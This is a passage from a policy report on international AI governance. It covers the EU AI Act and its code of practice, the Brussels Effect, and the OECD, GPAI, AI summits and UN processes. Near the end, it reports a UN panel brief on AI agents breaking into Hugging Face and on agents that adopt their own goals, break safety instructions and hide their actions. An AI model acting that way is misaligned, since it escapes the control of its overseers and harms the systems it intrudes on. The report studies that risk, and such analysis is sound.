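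Parts of the code resemble a formal management standard, including a commitment on who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance that this work is adequate. The people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment is close to the process standard that Cihon wanted, and the Commission's report links it to good practice in other safety-critical industries. But the code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

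Shared measures of AI capabilities have also developed outside ISO. The British AI Security Institute and METR run the tests that governments and companies use to judge dangerous capabilities, and they can replace a test when it becomes too easy for new models. Even the institute has struggled to keep its cyber tests hard enough, so a standards committee on a five-year revision cycle would have had little chance of keeping up.

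The formal bodies have contributed vocabulary and general methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its risk management terms from an ISO standard and finds unsolved problems specific to frontier AI at each stage of the process. National participation has also become a sign of good governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries and checks whether they have published AI standards, updated them since 2024 and become participating members of SC 42. A country could pass all three checks without having a standard for frontier models.

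### Would faster committees have helped?

The argument that the committees' only problem was slowness is strongest in Europe, where the subject was clear, the Commission had ordered the work, and the standards would have had legal force on the day the law applied. More money and an earlier start might have saved a year or more. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because their abilities can change greatly while committees write a standard. The AI Security Institute estimates that AI's cyber abilities double every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would double more than seven times in three years, roughly the time between the Commission's request and the first European standard.

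Even working faster, a committee can only standardise what experts already know how to do. Cihon acknowledged that his proposed measure of AI capabilities would have to wait for fundamental research. Six years later, Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, still found "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should do it. If safety researchers had filled SC 42 in 2019, they would probably have written a good standard for the image classifiers and game-playing systems of the time. Companies might then have been able to cite an outdated certificate when regulators asked for more.

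Cihon's alternative of developing good practice elsewhere and bringing it to ISO later has held up better. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes the same sequence. Developers would first use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to agree on the early signs that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. ISO and the IEC, or national bodies, would then turn the agreement into an official standard that laws could cite. Because the companies would write the first draft, their views about acceptable risk could end up in a text that regulators treat as neutral. Independent testers and safety researchers could contribute most at the second stage, when they could still challenge the thresholds.

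The AI Act already provides for such a transfer. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice until a harmonised standard is available. Following that standard would give them a presumption of compliance, which the code does not provide.

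## Relying on EU law to set rules for the world

Some people in the governance field expected the AI Act to matter far beyond Europe, which made Brussels look like a good place to work. Their argument assumed that the EU would regulate AI early and strictly, that people who understood advanced AI could improve the rules, that the rules would spread to other countries, and that there was no clearly better use of the same effort. Charlotte Siegmann of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Markus Anderljung of GovAI were unsure whether the rules would spread, so they investigated that question.

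Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the EU's AI Act would spread beyond the EU. The report appeared that August, but they had presented the work to outside audiences in September 2021, five months after the European Commission proposed the Act. Their forecast therefore predates ChatGPT and concerns a draft that differs a good deal from the final law.

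### How a European rule spreads

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. A company that wants to sell to the EU's 450 million consumers has to meet EU rules there. If a second version for other markets would cost more than it saves, the company sells the EU version everywhere, which is called the de facto effect. The company may then lobby other governments for similar rules, because rivals that sell only in those countries don't yet bear the same costs. The de jure effect occurs when a government copies EU rules.

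Siegmann and Anderljung adapted Bradford's account into five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

- Market properties: A large EU market makes leaving expensive. If the EU also accounts for a large share of worldwide sales, a separate version for everyone else is less worthwhile. A few multinational suppliers are more likely to standardise than many national ones.
- Stringency: EU rules must be stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect, or companies have nothing to carry abroad.
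- Regulatory capacity: Officials need the expertise to write workable rules, ideally before other governments do, and the means to punish violations.
- Inelastic demand: EU customers must keep buying despite higher prices or fewer features, and customers elsewhere must be willing to accept the EU version.
- Cost of separate versions: Maintaining two products must be expensive. It usually is when a rule forces a change early in development, which the authors call "early forking".

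Once a company has decided to stay in the EU, its choice comes down to a comparison of profits outside the EU. It sells the EU version everywhere if

R₁ − C₁ > R₂ − C₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue the EU version would earn outside the EU, and C₁ is the compliance cost that grows with sales there. R₂ and C₂ are the same quantities for a separate version. F is the fixed cost of making that version meet other countries' rules, and D is the cost of running two versions side by side.

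Governments could copy the Act because they think it is a good blueprint, encounter it in international bodies such as ISO, hear from multinationals that already follow it, or face EU trade conditions that push them towards it. Siegmann and Anderljung considered the last reason implausible for AI.

The usual precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users two of its main rights, to have their data deleted and to move it elsewhere. But the GDPR spread only partly. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 widely visited websites treated visitors from different countries. Only 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, and the websites made about half as many connections to tracking companies for visitors from Germany and Spain as for visitors from outside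 the EU. Because websites can easily tell where a visitor is, many give only Europeans the stricter treatment.

### The forecasts of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung's main predictions were specific enough to check later:

- Companies would probably sell some EU-compliant high-risk products elsewhere, especially medical devices and perhaps software for managing workers. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.
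- Spread was less likely for products with regional markets, such as credit scoring, and for the Act's outright bans.
- General-purpose models might also see an effect, depending on whether the Act came to cover them and whether compliance required changes early in training.
- Other governments would copy parts of the Act. China was more likely to do so than the United States, although states such as California might.
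- A "Washington Effect", in which American rules spread abroad, was less likely than a Brussels Effect, because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than the EU.

Alex Engler had argued for a more limited effect that June, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He expected products such as medical devices and robotic arms to follow EU rules worldwide, because a second production line for other markets is expensive. But manufacturers, foreign governments and international standards bodies would all help write the detailed rules, so the EU would not set them alone.

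For AI that makes decisions about people, Engler distinguished platforms from local software. LinkedIn matches jobs and candidates across a single worldwide network and can't easily isolate its European users. A company that builds a separate hiring model for each employer can follow the Act for European clients and skip its expensive requirements elsewhere. He also expected most websites to tell users worldwide when they were talking to a chatbot, because a notice costs almost nothing, though phone apps made for particular countries might not include one.

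The two forecasts are closer than their titles suggest, because Engler used "Brussels Effect" only for rules that the EU sets alone through the appeal of its market, while Siegmann and Anderljung used it for any spread of EU rules.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, which left no obvious place for a model that people can use for almost anything. Almada and Radu (2024) explain in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that this was a problem because a public body that built a chatbot for citizens on a company's language model would be responsible for the finished system but might be unable to fix the underlying model.

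Three months before ChatGPT came out, Siegmann and Anderljung noted that EU lawmakers might add rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT made the issue urgent, but Crum (2025) goes further in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, writing that its release triggered the new category. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for these models in late 2023, but negotiators agreed on them that December.

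The final Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models and publish certain information. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and track serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A new AI Office within the Commission supervises these developers, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

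The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and asks their developers to:

- write a framework that defines which levels of risk they will not accept
- assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation
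- send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market
- bring in independent evaluators in most cases
- protect the model from theft and report serious incidents

The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, but the company has to write down its decision and defend it to a regulator.

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer. Companies that refuse to sign must still show that they comply with the Act in another way. The Commission could not fine model developers during the first year that the Act's duties applied to them.

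### A frontier model sold worldwide

Suppose an American company trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and sells access to it in the EU and elsewhere.

Market conditions look favourable for EU rules to spread abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the global AI market, and only a few companies, nearly all multinational, make frontier models. The EU's rules for these models were also the strictest when they took effect. Almada and Radu had listed the AI Act's systemic-risk duties among the provisions most likely to exceed other countries' requirements.

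Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The training threshold is easy to measure, and a single office enforces the rules, but that office has been able to fine developers only since August 2026.

Demand is less clear-cut. Crum points out that customers can switch models fairly easily, which would hurt a developer whose model became worse or more expensive. But its competitors face the same law in Europe, and most customers elsewhere would hardly notice more thorough testing. Developers can also delay a European release. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

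The cost of separate versions depends on the rule, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a version free of EU requirements would earn $10 billion outside the EU. The EU version would lose 1% of those sales and add $50 million in compliance costs, leaving $9.85 billion. If a separate version needs its own training run and testing at a cost of $500 million, it leaves only $9.5 billion, and the company sells the EU version everywhere. If the difference is a label that engineers can switch off by country for $1 million, the separate version leaves $9.999 billion, and the company makes two. (Both calculations set C₂ and F at zero.)

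The five conditions therefore imply that a developer will test and secure one model for the whole world but vary its labels, notices and release dates. Almada and Radu reach a similar conclusion about the underlying models. Smaller companies that build products on these models can't make their own European versions, and even a large developer may find a second version too expensive.

This behaviour would not prove the EU's influence, since several leading developers had published safety frameworks before the Act applied, and sixteen companies had made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The Act added a legal duty that a company can't drop when its leadership or its competitors change, and a regulator entitled to see the results.

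The law also applies directly to foreign companies selling in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this legal reach from copying by governments and from voluntary adoption by companies. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, a safety test required by EU law protects people in other countries too, even if their governments ignore the Act. This is the most promising version of the field's theory for frontier AI, and it relies much less on imitation than the GDPR comparison suggests. But it fails if the developer keeps its most dangerous model out of the EU.

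### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

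The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff in AI, so companies now only have to take measures that support such training. It took machinery out of the Act's direct scope, leaving the Commission to add AI requirements under the separate machinery law. But from December 2026 it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The law firm Steptoe stresses that the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

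Crum writes that the Trump administration sided with technology companies against EU digital rules, and that its pressure, together with similar demands from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

However, the timing and content of the Omnibus suggest that Trump was not the main cause. In October 2024, before his re-election, EU leaders asked for action on two reports about European competitiveness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Commission has since proposed ten omnibus packages, on subjects including farming and chemicals. The Omnibus also kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall most directly on American AI developers. Nagrath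 (2026) was still complaining about these duties and the burden of the high-risk rules in September, in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*.

Late standards, which the European Union blames in the amendment's preamble, are a stronger explanation. The preamble is the lawmakers' own justification and deserves some suspicion, but the standards were late, and the postponement covers the rules that depended on them. Late standards can't explain the weaker training duty or the treatment of machinery. Those changes fit the general campaign to reduce burdens on business, which American pressure may have made easier to win.

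The delay also exposes a weakness in the forecasts. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's rules to spread partly because of its high regulatory capacity, and Almada and Radu thought the Act clearly met that condition. Both papers relied on the EU's long experience with product safety, but that experience did not produce standards or national authorities in time.

### Whether companies carried the rules abroad

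It is too early to judge the prediction about high-risk products. A company has little reason to sell a compliant medical device in Brazil or Japan before EU law requires one in Germany, which won't happen until August 2028. It is also too early to judge whether chatbot notices have spread, since the Act's transparency duties generally began to apply only in August 2026.

The most widely quoted evidence so far comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed data on 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reported in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, for Euronews, that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU. Of these non-EU companies, 35% were in the United States, more than in any other country. The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels Effect, though "not yet broad-based".

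Only 13% of the companies had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, cited the Act. The 47% of these that were outside the EU therefore amount to about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of the sample. About 34 of them were American.

Citing the Act also does not show that a company complies with it, since a company can mention the law in a policy document without changing a product. The wider report on the dataset, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), draws on public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on matters such as board oversight, but only 12.4% of companies in the whole dataset had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. According to a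 Thomson Reuters summary, 72% carried out no AI impact assessments.

Even full compliance by these companies might not be voluntary. The Euronews article first describes the non-EU companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, then explains that the Act applies to foreign companies whose AI is used in the EU. A hospital-software company in Boston with customers in Munich may cite the Act because it has to obey it. To show a de facto effect, researchers would need to compare what the company sells in Munich with what it sells in Chicago.

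Other evidence also gives the prediction little support. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that model developers still used the GDPR's vocabulary, but only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. Privacy policies are a narrow test, though, because the Act's safety duties would rarely appear in them. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, is optimistic about the Act but concedes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services.

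### Whether other governments copied the Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, is the best-known AI law after the EU's. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that it borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but drops the heavy inspection before a product's launch. Developers of "high-impact" systems must file a risk review with a ministry and may seek outside certification. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, compared with up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU. The law also comes with tax breaks and research money for Korean AI companies.

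Brazil came closer to copying the EU's structure. A 2023 bill sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and sent it to the lower house. Canada's 2022 bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, also resembled the EU approach, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

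Peru has passed two AI laws that resemble the EU's AI Act, though analysts quoted by CEPA doubt that it can enforce them. Chile has drafted a similar bill. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it belongs to the EU's single market and already adopts much EU law. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland chose lighter approaches. Some governments did borrow from the Act, as predicted, but most of them took its vocabulary and risk categories and left out the costly duties.

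Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to copy the EU's AI rules more than the United States would, but neither country has clearly copied more. They expected this because China had often used EU laws as models, most recently for its 2021 privacy law. They also warned that China was already writing its own AI rules, and this turned out to matter more than its record of copying. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, before the EU had finished its Act. The US Congress passed nothing similar to the Act, as they had expected.

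The EU's influence on California is harder to judge. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents, all of which have close equivalents in the EU code. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies that had signed the code as complying with state rules. Siegmann and Anderljung had described this kind of lobbying, in which a company that already follows EU rules asks another government to match them. The law Newsom signed the next month did not adopt OpenAI's proposal. SB 53 also uses the training threshold from Biden's order, and both the law and the code resemble frameworks that companies had already written. California plausibly borrowed something from Europe, but most of the resemblance comes from sources the two share.

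The prediction about a Washington Effect was correct in its intended sense, because the United States did not pass a stricter law for others to copy. However, it did not account for the possibility that an American government would press the EU to loosen its own rules.

Crum instead interprets this pattern through "experimentalist governance", a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which governments facing an uncertain problem try different solutions, watch the results and borrow selectively. Crum thinks the AI Act fits this theory better than it fits Bradford's. Much of the Act sets procedures and leaves detailed standards for later. It also has separate systems for high-risk uses and general-purpose models, either of which might eventually dominate. Other governments would find such a law hard to copy whole.

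The history of the training threshold supports Crum. The United States used one in October 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a lower one in December, and California adopted the earlier US threshold in 2025. Crum also expects a fragmented market in which providers can easily tailor their products to each country. This is reasonable for hiring software or a car's voice assistant, but less convincing for frontier AI, because only a few companies can afford to train the underlying models and they have good reason to train one for all markets.

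### The danger of spreading a weak rule

Almada and Radu worried about what would happen if the Act did spread. The EU had limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights directly, so it wrote the Act as a product-safety law under its power to regulate the single market. Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That definition works tolerably for a faulty lift but badly for discrimination and for small intrusions that become serious only when many systems repeat them.

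They called the result a "Brussels side-effect". Companies around the world might assume that a certificate based on the Act proved their systems respected people's rights, and so neglect harms that engineers can't easily measure. Governments short of technical staff might copy the Act, including its gaps. A separate human-rights treaty on AI, negotiated at the 46-member Council of Europe, could have filled some of those gaps, but the EU was trying to align it with the Act.

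The argument also applies to catastrophic risk. Crum objects that the Act does not address existential threats from AI. The code of practice partly meets his objection by requiring developers to assess the risk of loss of control, but it lets them set their own limits. If other governments accepted a signature on the code as proof of safety, they would spread those limits too.

Siegmann and Anderljung were only about 75% confident that a stronger Brussels Effect would be good. They were more confident that improving the EU's rules would be, because better rules would help Europeans even if nobody outside the EU followed them. Anderljung later worked on this by helping to draft the code.

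## From the OECD principles to the AI summits

The AI Act binds companies that sell in the EU, but nobody can pass a law like it for the whole world. In 2019 and 2020, researchers who wanted international rules hoped that governments with similar outlooks would first agree on principles, then build institutions around them, and later make some of the principles binding.

### Starting with soft law

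Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) made the most detailed argument for this route in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. International lawyers call a rule hard when it is precise and legally binding, and a third party such as a court can interpret and enforce it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought AI would probably need hard law eventually, because a country could gain a lot by breaking the rules and others would struggle to notice. But they also thought that states would not readily give up authority over a technology with military uses, and that nobody could yet say what the rules should cover.

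They therefore proposed an informal international organisation that would begin with non-binding guidelines. It needed to start early because conflicting national laws would be politically difficult to undo. Binding powers could come later, if governments wanted them. An existing body might also take on this role. Candidates included the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a French-Canadian project.

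GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance* described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create lasting institutions. It said several noteworthy institutions had emerged in 2020.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp were more doubtful in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). World trade offered an encouraging but slow precedent. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26% tariff cut in eight months, but their agreement took decades to grow into the World Trade Organization, and a later round among 125 parties needed 91 months to cut tariffs by 38%. A body with strict rules tends to lose members, and one that admits everyone tends to have weak rules. Cihon and his co-authors expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being, and warned that a badly designed central organisation could be worse than none because it might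 block better ones.

The OECD's record was not encouraging either. Cihon (2019) pointed out in *AI & Global Governance* that the OECD's privacy principles took nearly 40 years to gain real force, and did so only after the EU acted.

### The OECD principles and a definition that spread

OECD countries adopted their AI principles in May 2019. The principles call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights, is transparent and safe, and has someone accountable for it. The OECD can compare countries' policies and publish the results, but it cannot penalise anyone. In June the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, which are also non-binding. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) points out that the G20 endorsement brought in China and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD.

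The most durable part of the OECD text has been its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Congress used almost the same words in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and Biden's executive order on AI adopted that Act's definition. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition so that the objectives could be "explicit or implicit" and the system "infers" from its input how to produce an output. The EU copied most of the new wording into Article 3 of the AI Act. Close versions also appear in the Council of Europe's AI treaty, Texas's 2025 AI law and California's SB 53.

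Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the definition through to a United Nations report of July 2026 and objects to the changes. In 2023 the definition stopped mentioning the people who set a system's objectives, and the UN's version, in which AI systems "perceive, learn and act", does not mention objectives either. Salvaggio fears that policies built on such a definition will overlook the developers. This criticism of the UN text is fair, but the omission is less of a problem in the AI Act, which assigns its duties to the companies that provide and use AI systems.

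A common definition makes it easier for companies and regulators in different countries to understand each other. It probably did little about catastrophic risk, because the rules for frontier models depend on thresholds for how much computing power a developer used, and those thresholds did not come from the OECD.

### What became of the Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada wanted something more ambitious than principles, and in 2018 they proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. At the 2019 G7 summit, every member except the United States supported it. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the Trump administration joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The administration also got the name changed to the Global Partnership on AI, because it wanted no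 association with climate policy.

GPAI began in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the EU and India. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris ran the expert groups. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the groups worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. No group dealt specifically with catastrophic risk.

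To attract members, GPAI's founders let them expect small, voluntary or in-kind contributions. The resulting budget was so uncertain that staff often left. Governments also found it nearly impossible to fund centres run by other governments. Members felt that France and Canada controlled the work. The experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was a matter for governments and that GPAI should produce practical tools. Brookings found few useful outputs and considered the growth to 29 members GPAI's clearest success.

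In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI programme, forming a partnership of 44 countries (OECD 2024). GPAI kept its name and gained access to a steadier budget. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the EU. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists annual dues of €20,000 for countries that join. If all 46 paid that much, the dues would raise €920,000 a year. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million, and GPAI can manage on less only because the OECD supports it.

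GPAI therefore survived, but as part of an existing organisation and without the role its founders intended. When its ministers met in February 2026, their plans included studying how AI could transform agriculture, according to OECD (2026).

### Four summits

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) found that existing bodies performed only a few of the international functions that advanced AI might require. Four months later Britain held its AI summit at Bletchley Park, outside both the OECD and GPAI. GPAI had little money and did not include China, which Britain invited to the summit.

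| Summit | Who signed the main texts | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm; governments would study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, without China; 16 companies signed separate commitments | Cooperation between safety institutes; companies would publish safety frameworks |
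| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary initiatives, mainly on access to AI and its benefits |

At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments that did not include China also agreed with leading companies that public institutes should test new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, but it gave the new British and American institutes a reason to ask for access to the models.

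The summits' focus changed most in Paris. France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Britain gave a different reason for refusing to sign the summit declaration, complaining that it was too vague about global governance and national security. The change was not just Vance's doing, since Leicht had written two months earlier that the French government seemed to have made interfering with safety efforts a central priority.

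India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused on adoption, skills and investment. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI in his speech. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, said after the summit that people in global policy circles considered it impolite to discuss very powerful AI, and that many of them saw "artificial general intelligence" as an American imperialist idea.

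The summit series had no permanent secretariat or fixed agenda, so each host could choose a new subject. More countries joined as the promises became less specific, much as Cihon and his co-authors would have expected. The most detailed promises were made in Seoul, where the leaders' declaration had only eleven signatories and the companies signed a separate text.

The summits mostly bypassed the earlier bodies. The G7 stayed closer to the original plan. Its 2023 Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD runs the system through which companies report on it. More than 50 countries joined a group supporting the process. But when the G7 leaders met in June 2026, their texts did not mention it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). France had invited AI executives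 to a working lunch with the leaders, and one of the main results on AI concerned child safety.

### What companies delivered after Seoul

The 16 companies in Seoul included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They promised that by the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Each company would define thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

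In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including ten of the original 16. One of the ten, xAI, had released only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six. METR's list did not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

On paper, the companies with the most capable models had therefore mostly kept their promises. Whether they had kept them for each model was more contentious. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety testing. Google had published a model card some weeks after the release and maintained that it was honouring its commitments.

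The frameworks are also weak by some outside standards. SaferAI rates how well companies manage risk, and by mid-2026 its highest score was 35%, for Anthropic. SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management, so its scale is demanding. But a company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would have scored only 59%, so the industry as a whole seems not to have worked out some of what SaferAI expects.

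Part of the Seoul text did become law, but in separate jurisdictions. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had expected soft law to harden internationally. SB 53 requires a safety framework, and signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to one. Mistral, which had missed the Seoul deadline, signed the EU code a few months later. Several companies had frameworks before Seoul, but the summit made the practice more common before lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento wrote it into their rules.

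### The scientific reports and the network of institutes

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chairs it. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full report, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report summarises evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. The United States backed the first full report but declined to back the second.

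This is close to the panel that France and Canada had wanted in 2018. Bengio had co-chaired GPAI's group on responsible AI, so both the idea and one of GPAI's leading scientists remained involved after GPAI lost its independence. That fits Dafoe's view that much of the value of early governance work lies in the people it trains and connects.

Some of the safety report's content has reached policymakers. At an expert discussion held by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers, participants said that California's rules on reporting incidents drew partly on the report. They also said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appeared in Chinese AI law. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and campaigns against superintelligence, complained that an October 2025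 update to the report left out extinction and loss of control. The report depends on the support of 30 governments, which creates some incentive for caution.

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed that their safety institutes should cooperate. Members of the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and have since tested models together, which helps them compare methods and see where the same test gives different results. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the American centre had done with its own name six months earlier. The network cannot require a company to submit a model or a government to act on a result.

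### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. There was no consensus in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Its preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so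 would politicise the evidence.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls it the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate and reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended. Delegates had little common ground beyond wanting wider access to AI. The EU, Australia and Uruguay asked for AI grounded in human rights law, but the statement from the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Turkey's.

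The written consultation beforehand showed a similar division. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Few of those groups seem to have meant extinction by this. CeSIA searched the 1,534 submissions for exact strings of text, then read those flagged for "AI pursuing its own goals". Only around ten, about 0.7%, described a danger such as extinction or permanent human disempowerment. The true number may be somewhat higher, because an exact search misses submissions that make the point in other words. It is unlikely to be much higher, since CeSIA wants the subject discussed more and had little reason to undercount. More than 200 submissions, about 13%, called for "red lines" that AI must not cross.

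The UN's scientific panel was more direct in a brief on OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, published on 21 September, about two months after the incident. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the brief's main findings. The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It saw the immediate lesson as being that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

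The UN process is therefore better at assessing evidence than at making rules. Its future is also uncertain, because the panel's mandate lasts three years and the Dialogue's covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### China and the like-minded approach

Like-minded democracies can agree quickly, but their agreements don't bind the countries they leave out. The OECD has never included China, and the US government joined GPAI partly to isolate it. The UN panel estimated that China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with about 75% for the United States. Cihon identified China's exclusion as a weakness in 2019, noting that the country took part in writing international standards but in few other efforts to govern AI.

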